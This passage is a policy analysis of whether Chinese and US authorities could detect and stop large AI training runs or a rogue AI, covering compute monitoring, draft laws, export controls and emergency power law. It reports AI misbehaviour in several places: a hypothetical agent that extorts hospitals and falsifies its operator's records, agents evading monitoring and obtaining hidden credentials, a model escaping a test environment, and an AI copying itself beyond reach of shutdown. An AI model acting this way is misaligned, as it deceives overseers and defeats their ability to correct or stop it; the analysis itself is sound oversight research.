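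Even so, the records could reveal a very large training run. Xiamen measures compute in P, where one P is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly one H100. A customer in the manual's sample data uses 100 P, which at 40% utilisation would take about 79 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in 90 days, a developer would have to rent about 32,000 P, and an official who looked at the data would be unlikely to miss it. High GPU use around the clock with little internet traffic would also suggest training, but the manual's network records don't separate traffic inside the data centre from traffic outside it.

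It isn't clear how much of this detail reaches the national platform. Other cities may collect less, and a province could pass on only totals.

The monitoring also probably misses many private clusters. The ministry's interconnection plan covers only "public" computing resources. The plan doesn't define the term, but it seems to mean compute that outside customers can use, whoever owns it, since the plan aims to connect the public resources of leading companies by 2026. If so, the plan covers machines that Alibaba rents out but may not cover a cluster that it keeps for training its own models. Xiamen's manual also labels every pool of machines "public". The September announcements that claimed national coverage didn't mention companies' own clusters.

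Gao's estimate of 70% fits a system with large gaps, although his database may not be the ministry's platform. If the missing 30% is mostly private clusters, it could include much of the compute that Chinese companies use to train their best models.

### How much compute China counts

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing power", the official term for AI compute, at the end of June 2026, up 177% from 788 EFLOPS a year earlier. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The ministry's target for the end of 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, about four and a half times the June 2026 total. That would require growth of about 40% a year, far slower than the recent pace.

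The June 2026 figure assumes 16-bit numbers (FP16), as Economic Information Daily specifies. If every chip were an H100, the conversion would be:

2,185 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.2 million chips

Most chips in China are slower than the H100. One example in Xiamen's manual lists a Huawei card at 280 trillion operations per second, and at that speed China's official total would take about 7.8 million cards. The real number depends on the mix of chips but is certainly in the millions. Measured in H100s, the official total is only about one and a half times the capacity of a single American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

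The official total may be too high. It adds up the maximum speeds of chips, including idle ones. If data centres reported speeds that assume sparsity, the H100 equivalent would fall to 1.1 million. Xiamen tells data centres to report the highest value when a manufacturer gives a range. Some of the growth could come from better counting, because many provinces joined the platform during the same year. But the total would be too low if it leaves out private clusters.

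Comparisons with older Chinese figures can also mislead. Until recently the government's main target was 300 EFLOPS by 2025, measured with 32-bit numbers (FP32), which chips process more slowly. Using such figures, a provincial government department estimated that China had 27% of the world's computing power in 2021, against 31% for the United States, and would overtake it by 2025. Tao cites a very different estimate for AI compute, from the research organisation RAND, in which the American lead in high-performance GPU clusters could be as much as tenfold.

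### Where the state's reach ends

Private companies own a large part of China's AI compute. Alibaba leads the market for AI cloud services, and ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu have significant shares, according to Jernite and colleagues. Private companies are also building in the state's chosen locations. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. One reason is cheap electricity, which costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

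The government still has plenty of influence over these companies through its control of their land, electricity and permits. In the early 2020s, it used a regulatory crackdown to limit the power of the largest technology firms. Officials can pressure a company such as Alibaba to change its plans, but the company's own engineers decide which jobs run on its chips each day.

Provinces' goals don't always match Beijing's either. Local officials advance their careers by delivering visible results in industries the central government favours, and a new AI data centre is highly visible. Cities bid against one another for AI companies. American Affairs reports that a typical compute voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but that Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan a year for vouchers and has set up a 3 billion yuan industry fund,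 according to Lian (2026). The city already has about 125 EFLOPS of computing power and aims to become the "computing valley" of the world.

This competition has helped China build quickly but has also produced data centres with too few customers. Hanso cites a May 2025 report from a Beijing industry association that found only 34 to 41% of rack space in use in three western clusters, Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei. The national target for the end of that year was at least 60%. Many western sites mostly stored data, and Chinese analysts began to call the project "East Data, West Storage". Some local governments had built for the subsidies without a clear idea of who would use the machines. Zhongwei now pays incentives to builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment.

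These figures are more than a year old, and they measure empty racks rather than idle chips. However, CAICT made a similar complaint in its *Research Report on AI Computing Infrastructure Enablement* (November 2025), which found that use of AI data centres varied widely and singled out those led by local governments or state-backed investors. Ownership gives the state control over these data centres, but this matters little for frontier AI if developers train their models elsewhere.

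Spare capacity also can't easily replace a large cluster. CAICT says training a large general-purpose model takes a high-end cluster of around 10,000 chips. A typical smaller centre, with a few hundred petaflops, can train small models or run finished ones. Half-empty centres in different provinces can't be combined to train a frontier model, at least until the national network works as planned.

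Chinese developers have therefore rented advanced NVIDIA chips abroad, mostly in South-east Asia. The Chinese government has legal authority over these developers, but the data centres are on foreign territory and usually outside its monitoring system, and it cannot control whether the chips remain available.

The United States also limits Chinese companies' remote access to such chips, and it tightened those limits in November 2026. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its rival Moonshot warned that the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Some sellers of NVIDIA chips now refuse to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds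 from renting to Chinese firms* (2026).

American policy may give Beijing more control over Chinese AI developers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for NVIDIA chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. If they also move their overseas training to China, more of it will run on Chinese chips in data centres that Chinese officials can enter, even if the companies' own clusters stay off the national platform.

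## Whether China's oversight of computing serves safety

Chinese officials have used their influence over data centres mainly for industrial policy. They could also use it to prevent an AI disaster, such as a model that helps criminals attack power grids or one that escapes human control. The argument that China could do so has four premises:

1. The state can identify large training runs.
2. It can deny them compute or stop them.
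3. It regards catastrophic risk as a reason to do so.
4. Its officials would act even against a leading Chinese company.

The argument fails if any of these is false. There is good evidence that Beijing could stop a training run in China, but much less evidence that it would want to.

### Finding a large training run

A very large training run on rented Chinese machines would stand out in records like Xiamen's, although the national monitoring network probably misses many private clusters. Training abroad is a bigger gap in China's oversight. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written for the Asia Society, an American institution, covers July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Practitioners at the conference told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Graylin concludes that Chinese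 companies still train frontier models largely on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad.

More of this training could move to China. At the conference, Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which fills 160 cabinets and links up to 8,192 Huawei chips so that they work almost like a single machine. Triolo expects state-backed clouds and telecoms operators to be among the first users. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has already trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. But Triolo thinks Moonshot will probably keep its most important training on NVIDIA chips as long as it can get them.

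Officials can also question developers directly. Chinese developers keep in regular, informal contact with regulators, according to *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Graylin and colleagues report that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, and that central and local governments want shares in other start-ups. A regulator or shareholder can ask about a training run in Malaysia as easily as one in Beijing, but has to trust the company's answer. Outsiders can't tell how much the government learns this way.

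### Stopping it

The Chinese government could stop a run in a domestic data centre, since it controls the land, the electricity and many of the operators. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by cutting its power, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. If a Chinese company were doing the run abroad, Beijing could order it to stop, because its managers and most of its business are in China.

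This power is much weaker once a company has published a model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them, and the Chinese government can't switch off copies in other countries. To prevent harm from such a model, officials would have to act during training or before release.

China's current rules mostly apply after training, once a company offers a model to the public. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, points out that China already has an extensive system of rules, assessments, registration and technical standards for AI. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services are central to this system. A company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion must register its algorithm and carry out a security assessment. It must also keep banned content out of the model's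 answers. But the measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can train a model of any size before these duties begin.

The Interim Measures' article on promoting the industry encourages companies to share computing power and use secure chips. No legal duty under the measures depends on computing power. Regulators can suspend a service for serious violations, but the measures don't provide for cutting off the company's access to chips or other computing power.

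Newer rules deal more directly with loss of control. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These duties depend on what a system does, not on how much compute was used to train it.

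The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. China could write a similar rule, and its officials would have better data than most to enforce it with. However, the industry ministry collects that data, while a different agency, the CAC, regulates models.

### Compute in the draft AI laws

China has no general AI law yet. In July 2026, a spokesperson for the NDRC, the planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one (Sina Finance, 2026). Two groups of Chinese scholars have published unofficial drafts, which show how Chinese legal experts think about regulating compute.

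The earlier draft comes from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of it. The draft's two articles on compute deal only with supply. The state would build data centre clusters, share public computing power and encourage trade in computing resources.

The safety duties are elsewhere in the draft. The government would keep a "negative list" of risky AI products and services, and a company would need a permit before starting research and development on anything listed. Officials would normally have 45 days to decide after accepting an application. They would draw up the list based on AI's economic and social importance and the harm it could do if someone attacked or misused it. The draft doesn't mention training compute as a criterion, but officials could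 presumably list very large models.

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the later draft, written by seven experts including an engineer at the industry ministry's research academy. The four articles that discuss compute at any length are mainly about supply too, covering planning, green construction, connecting data centres and giving small companies access. They would also impose a few security duties, requiring builders to use trustworthy hardware and software and operators to inspect their facilities regularly.

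One provision would let a provincial government transfer computing infrastructure to another operator if "significant risks" arise in running it or its current operator can no longer run it. The stated purpose is to keep the infrastructure running, and the provision gives officials no power to shut it down.

The draft does later use compute as a trigger for stricter rules. "Critical AI" would include foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots) if they reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft gives no numbers. If a model has to meet all three conditions, an unreleased model would not qualify, however large, because it has no users. Developers of critical AI would have to assess its risks every year and prepare an emergency plan, and officials could make random inspections.

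The draft's enforcement powers are the closest it comes to using compute as a sanction. If officials have evidence that someone has used equipment for illegal AI development, they could seize it with their department head's approval. The equipment could presumably include a company's chips.

| | Model law (2023) | Scholars' draft (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim of the compute articles | More supply, wider sharing | More supply, secure hardware, continuous operation |
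| Is compute a trigger? | No | Yes, for some foundation models, with no figure |
| When the strictest duties begin | Before research and development | Once the AI counts as "critical" |
| Can officials seize equipment? | Not mentioned | Yes, if used illegally |
| Maximum fine, as a share of annual revenue | 4% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues' draft law would also require developers of general-purpose AI to make it safe through "value alignment", which means training it to act on human values, and to report their safety assessments to the government. Few laws contain such a duty. But the draft exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI. If that includes open-weight models, the law would not cover many of China's most capable models.

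### What officials say and what regulators do

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control over AI for several years. A safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 did not rule out that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Version 3.0, from September 2026, focuses more on agents and open-source AI. It is not mandatory, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

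Senior leaders made stronger statements in 2026. At the Shanghai conference in July, President Xi Jinping called for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control. One leading AI safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). But Chen also named advanced American models as a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, a risk the government could address by strengthening cyber defences without restricting any Chinese developer.

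In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not intend and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. Some readers might take the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

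To address the dangers it warns about, Qing Yuan's essay proposes international cooperation, better tools for testing and monitoring AI, and red lines that developers may not cross. It does not call for slowing AI development. It mentions computing power only as something that developing countries lack and that others should help them get, and does not suggest that governments use it to control AI.

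The NDRC treated compute in much the same way in November. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*, published by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), reports that NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised faster legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. The article's introduction presents this as a set of standards covering data, computing power and algorithms, but Wang's quoted words describe those three as things for the state to support. Companies would have to disclose risks and incidents, but would also get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes for testing products under looser rules.

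Chinese officials' promises of "safety" can also mislead English readers, because the word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in Chinese policy it has often meant public order. People close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice AI safety means security and control of information. Regulators concentrate on keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output and give comparatively little attention to whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control over AI to make little progress with them.

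Graylin found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules, which they already find burdensome. Several people argued that American chip controls make this worse, because companies short of compute use less of it for testing. That may be true, but Chinese companies also have an interest in getting the controls lifted. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa gives another reason for the developers' approach to safety: they think they can build on American companies' work on alignment and security.

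Graylin's account relies on conversations with unnamed people in July, before the newest framework and the *Qiushi* essay. Triolo left the same conference more hopeful. He thinks the older focus on public order is beginning to change, and describes a growing network of Chinese organisations that study loss of control and test advanced models. Both accounts could be right if researchers have moved faster than regulators.

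Beijing has shown no interest in slowing AI down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering". This partly reflects suspicion of who was proposing it, since a slowdown could preserve the American lead. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Beijing will take AI safety seriously only once it sees the problem as its own. He compares this to climate change, on which he thinks China reached a turning point in the late 2000s.

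Officials who believe they can always shut an AI system down may also worry less about losing control of it and see less need to write rules in advance. That belief would be wrong if the model had already copied itself elsewhere or its developer had published it.

### The October export controls

Beijing's most concrete restriction on AI in 2026 was a set of draft export controls, which the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

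Two ministries have proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026), in *Two ministries propose to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies*. The ban would also cover high-performance agents built for defence and other sensitive uses, and models trained on core national data. Technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence.

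A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the aims of the export controls included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Protecting Chinese technology is clearly another aim. Analysts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) stressed the need to stop core technologies leaving the country.

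The list has large gaps as a safety measure. Its controls apply only when technology leaves China, so they don't restrict what a company trains or uses at home. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets their software send requests to the model). The company would at least keep the model on its own machines, where it could cut off a customer or shut the model down. A company loses this control when it publishes the model's weights, yet open-source AI releases would get licences almost automatically. The ministries also plan to exempt technology that is already public.

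The same easy licensing would apply to technology that Chinese companies send to computing centres they build and run abroad. This could move more training out of reach of the domestic monitoring network. But Beijing would have more authority over a Chinese operator abroad than over a foreign cloud provider that rents chips to Chinese developers.

The controls do show that the government can move quickly. Companies had until 15 November to comment on the draft, but they had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on the day it came out. The notice that Xinhua published requires them to report the recipient, destination country, technology, intended use and expected price. The government could require developers to register large training runs in a similar way.

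### Acting against a leading company

Beijing has restrained powerful technology companies before, most recently in the crackdown of the early 2020s, but it is less clear whether the government would do so over a dangerous AI model. ChinaTalk notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 without visible close scrutiny from the government. The companies may have cleared the releases with regulators in private, but the government doesn't seem to check new models for dangerous cyber or biological capabilities.

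Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. That month, heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that they faced no pressure to stop publishing weights. Graylin offered three explanations: the companies did not yet know about the limits, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. The October draft, with its easy licences for open-source AI, best fits the third explanation.

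Four ChinaTalk writers estimated what Beijing would do if a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic did not initially release to the public. They considered an ordinary release, early access for ministries and trusted companies, and a secret model for the state. Three of the writers put the combined chance of the last two, which both restrict access, at 80%, 65% and 55%. The fourth, Irene Zhang, thought a secret model was the most likely outcome, at 45%. These are informed guesses, but none of the four was confident that Beijing would allow an ordinary release.

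All this evidence concerns the sale or release of AI. Stopping a training run would be harder to justify, because officials would have to act on a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet. They would also set back a Chinese company competing with American ones.

State ownership could make officials more reluctant to delay a model. Investors value DeepSeek partly because they expect the state to support it as a national champion. As a shareholder, the state can give DeepSeek instructions, but it would also share in the losses from a delay. Local leaders also have reasons to protect their companies. According to Graylin, their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A serious AI accident would threaten stability, but until one happens, the other three criteria give local leaders reason to protect the company.

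Officials would also need advice from people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the outcome, and China has few of them. One of the ChinaTalk writers warns that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also "has a horse in the AI race". Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable Chinese organisation for testing frontier models. It runs OpenCompass, a testing system that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But the laboratory has government support and commercial interests, and it builds its own frontier models, so it would be judging its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve the model.

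Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, and anyone can test a published model. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. By then its developer, Moonshot, had announced the model, and ChinaTalk was already describing it as released. To catch such behaviour in time, a Chinese evaluator would need access to models before release and the authority to delay them.

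Beijing could probably create such an evaluator faster than most governments, since it already has the laboratories, a registration system and close contact with developers, but making the evaluator independent would be much harder. The security services might want a model with exceptional hacking abilities for themselves, and ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, doubts that Xi would give such an ability away by letting a company publish the model. Keeping the model secret would stop criminals from downloading it but would not make it easier to control. The officials deciding whether it was safe to run would also belong to the same state that wanted to use it.

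## What the United States government can do about data centres on its soil

No single public authority supervises the AI compute in the United States, most of which belongs to private companies. From 2023 until January 2025, the federal government required companies to report their largest clusters. In an emergency, the government would depend heavily on companies to shut down their own systems, because officials have no quick legal way to cut off a data centre's power.

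### Divided authority

A new data centre needs the cooperation of several bodies, none of which is responsible for checking what its computers will do. A city or county council usually decides whether a company may build on the land. A local utility connects the site to the grid, often on terms that a state commission has approved. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity markets and the high-voltage lines that cross state borders. Grid operators balance electricity supply and demand. The largest, PJM Interconnection, serves more than 67 million people from Chicago to Virginia.

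The United States government pays attention to data centres mainly because of how much electricity they use. The Belfer Center at Harvard cites a forecast by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

Federal policy since 2025 has mostly aimed to get data centres built faster. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a July 2025 executive order that speeds up federal permits for data centre projects, defined as those that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI work. The government uses this legal definition of a large AI data centre to grant faster permits, not to require reports. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since ordered changes to transmission rules to support data centre construction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators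 order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

### The 2023 reporting duty

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, was the US government's most serious attempt to find out who had large amounts of compute. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information from industries important to national defence.

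The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster in one data centre, with fast links between its machines and a top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

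For H100s running on 16-bit numbers, the hardware threshold works out as:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

At 1.4 kW per chip, such a cluster draws about 140 MW. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. A developer willing to wait 90 days would need only about 32,000 H100s. That is too few to count as a large cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the training run.

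Newer chips would have brought much smaller sites under the rule. The order counted operations without specifying a number format. On 8-bit numbers, about 5,700 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips reach 10²⁰ operations per second and draw about 14 MW.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly. Companies would have notified the bureau of any training runs or clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then had 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

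President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never finalised the rule.

US officials would have learned less about daily operations from the scheme than Chinese officials learn from Xiamen's platform, because a quarterly report can't show which customer is using which chips today. But the US reports would have identified large training runs, which Xiamen's daily reports have no field for. The scheme would not have given officials the power to stop a run.

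Federal officials now rely more on what companies choose to tell them, although some states have passed reporting laws for frontier developers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have agreed to show US authorities new AI tools and capabilities, according to the German broadcaster DW. These agreements can help officials learn what a model can do, but they don't provide a record of where it is running.

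### Six steps to stop a rogue AI

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could both quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

The paper covers models in use rather than in training, so officials would have to search among more and smaller sites. It also distinguishes loss of control from ordinary misuse, in which there is a person officials can order to stop.

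Cutting the power is the last of six steps in the paper's "escalation ladder", because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Step | Action | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it or cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
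| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers, exchanges and the owner of the rented space | Officials must reach many companies, using unsuitable or untested legal powers |
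| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Private companies control the first five steps, although a court or an official might order them to act. The government itself acts only at the sixth step, and even then a utility or grid operator would probably have to carry out the decision.

Officials would need the last step only if the earlier ones had failed. The developer might be unwilling to act because of the cost or the legal risk, or unable to act because it no longer controls the system. The system might have turned the company's monitoring against it. Or the people involved might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. These failures could easily happen together, because a capable AI system could cause them by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise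 shut it down. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from testing that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring, and note that some have obtained credentials unknown to their operators.

In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting money from them. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or its hardware. The firm doesn't notice because the agent has falsified its records.

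The paper deliberately considers a moderately dangerous system. In a national catastrophe, officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles. If the agent could set itself up elsewhere before anyone issued an order, cutting the power would probably achieve nothing, and some agents already seem able to move that quickly. An electrical shutdown is most useful between these extremes, when officials can identify the hardware the system is running on and the system can't easily leave it.

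The paper analyses the law and institutions involved in a hypothetical case, since no American government has tried to cut the power to a rogue AI. Its pessimistic conclusions apply mainly when the developer can't or won't help. In 2026 an export-control order made Anthropic switch off two models, which shows that the US government can stop a model at the third step when its developer complies.

### What emergency law allows

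The Brown finding may seem surprising because the Energy Secretary has broad emergency powers over electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, section 202(c) of that 1935 law lets the Energy Department order almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates.

However, Congress wrote the section to keep electricity flowing. It applies during a war, or in an emergency caused by a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". The Secretary can then order temporary connections and the generation, delivery and transmission of electricity. The section doesn't mention disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing. The government could argue that a rogue AI is one of the "other causes" and that authority over delivery includes authority to halt it, but it would be making a new argument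 during an emergency.

The Energy Department has already tested the limits of its emergency authority by ordering the Campbell power plant in Michigan to keep running, although state and federal regulators had decided the grid didn't need it. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, discusses the order. The parties are now in court over who should pay for the resulting losses and whether anyone should have incurred them. An Energy Secretary who interprets "emergency" this broadly might use the same authority against a data centre, but could expect a lawsuit.

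In 2015, Congress added a separate power for "grid security emergencies", such as cyberattacks on the electricity system. The President has to declare the emergency in writing before the Secretary of Energy can issue orders, under procedures the department published in the Federal Register (2018). An AI agent that attacked the grid might meet the definition, but one that only extorted money from hospitals probably wouldn't.

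Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid include no urgent procedure for disconnecting a building whose software suddenly endangers people thousands of miles away, because the people who wrote the rules did not imagine this could happen.

Officials could ask a court to order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues consider this the realistic route if companies don't act voluntarily. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if the case is urgent enough. But officials would first need to know where the system was running, which company to take to court and what legal grounds they had. In the paper's example, the company running the agent would tell the judge that it had found nothing wrong in its records.

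### Backup power

Even a lawful and immediate order to cut grid power might not stop the computers, because data centres have batteries and generators to keep them running through a blackout. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. To stop the generators, officials would have to enter the site or persuade the operator to turn them off, which is the fourth step of the ladder. Chinese officials would face the same problem, though they would probably find it easier to enter the site.

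A sudden disconnection can also endanger other electricity users. The Belfer Center reports that in July 2024 a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid at once. This left the grid with 1,500 MW more power than it needed, and operators had to make emergency adjustments to prevent failures from spreading. Cutting off Amazon's Indiana site at full load would remove at least two-thirds as much demand at once, so a grid operator would want warning.

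The Energy Department has used its emergency powers on data centres repeatedly in 2026, but only to relieve the grid. In January, Energy Secretary Chris Wright let the grid operator PJM direct data centres, factories and other large sites to switch on their generators during a cold snap, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). A similar order in May lasted three days. The law firm Gibson Dunn concluded in *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* that grid operators could increasingly force private generators into service with the department's approval.

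Between May and July, the department issued six such authorisations for PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which operates from Montana to Louisiana. Grid operators told Spotlight PA (2026) that they had not yet needed to use them that summer. In October, another order again let a grid company direct large customers to backup power, as Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*.

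At least one of these orders allowed for forced disconnection. PJM told the department that it might ask utilities to cut large customers off from grid power where the law permits, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). So utilities may be able to disconnect a data centre at short notice. But the orders are meant to move data centres onto their own generators, which can keep the chips running, so an official trying to stop a rogue AI would also need the generators shut off.

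Texas has gone further than most states in planning how to disconnect data centres from the grid. The Spokesman-Review reported that a law Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 led the state's utility commission to work out when and how their power can be cut. The law is about grid shortages, not AI safety, but equipment that lets a grid operator disconnect a site remotely would work just as well in an AI emergency if the legislature allowed that use and the site's backup power were also shut off.

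Other policies may weaken the government's control over data centres' electricity supply. In March 2026 several large technology companies signed a voluntary "ratepayer protection pledge" to bring their own energy for new data centres, so that households would not pay for it. Some companies are also installing gas generators on site because the grid can't supply them soon enough. If a data centre has its own power plant, a utility can cut off much less of its electricity.

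In October 2026, federal regulators also rejected a plan to put more of the burden of power shortages on data centres, according to *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American.

### Proposals to stop dangerous AI

Several proposals from 2026 would give officials a clearer power to stop an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require leading AI companies to build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill came after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, according to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. DW explains that the company would disable or slow down the software processes the AI depends on, rather than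 use a physical switch.

This is the third step on the Brown ladder, backed by a government order. It would help if a developer could stop its model but was reluctant to. It might do little about an agent like the one in the Brown example, which runs on machines that the original developer doesn't control. More broadly, Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

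An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, also supports faster incident reporting. Companies would have seven days to inform a federal department, which would have to notify Congress of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

In November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to report incidents and publish more about their safety practices, and would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a trade website. It would reportedly also guarantee independent inspectors a place inside AI companies.

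The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that show listed warning signs, and would pause the development of advanced AI. The bill would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, the magazine Reason reported. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would be hard to enforce unless the government could find prohibited training runs, which the 2023 reporting duty would have helped it do.

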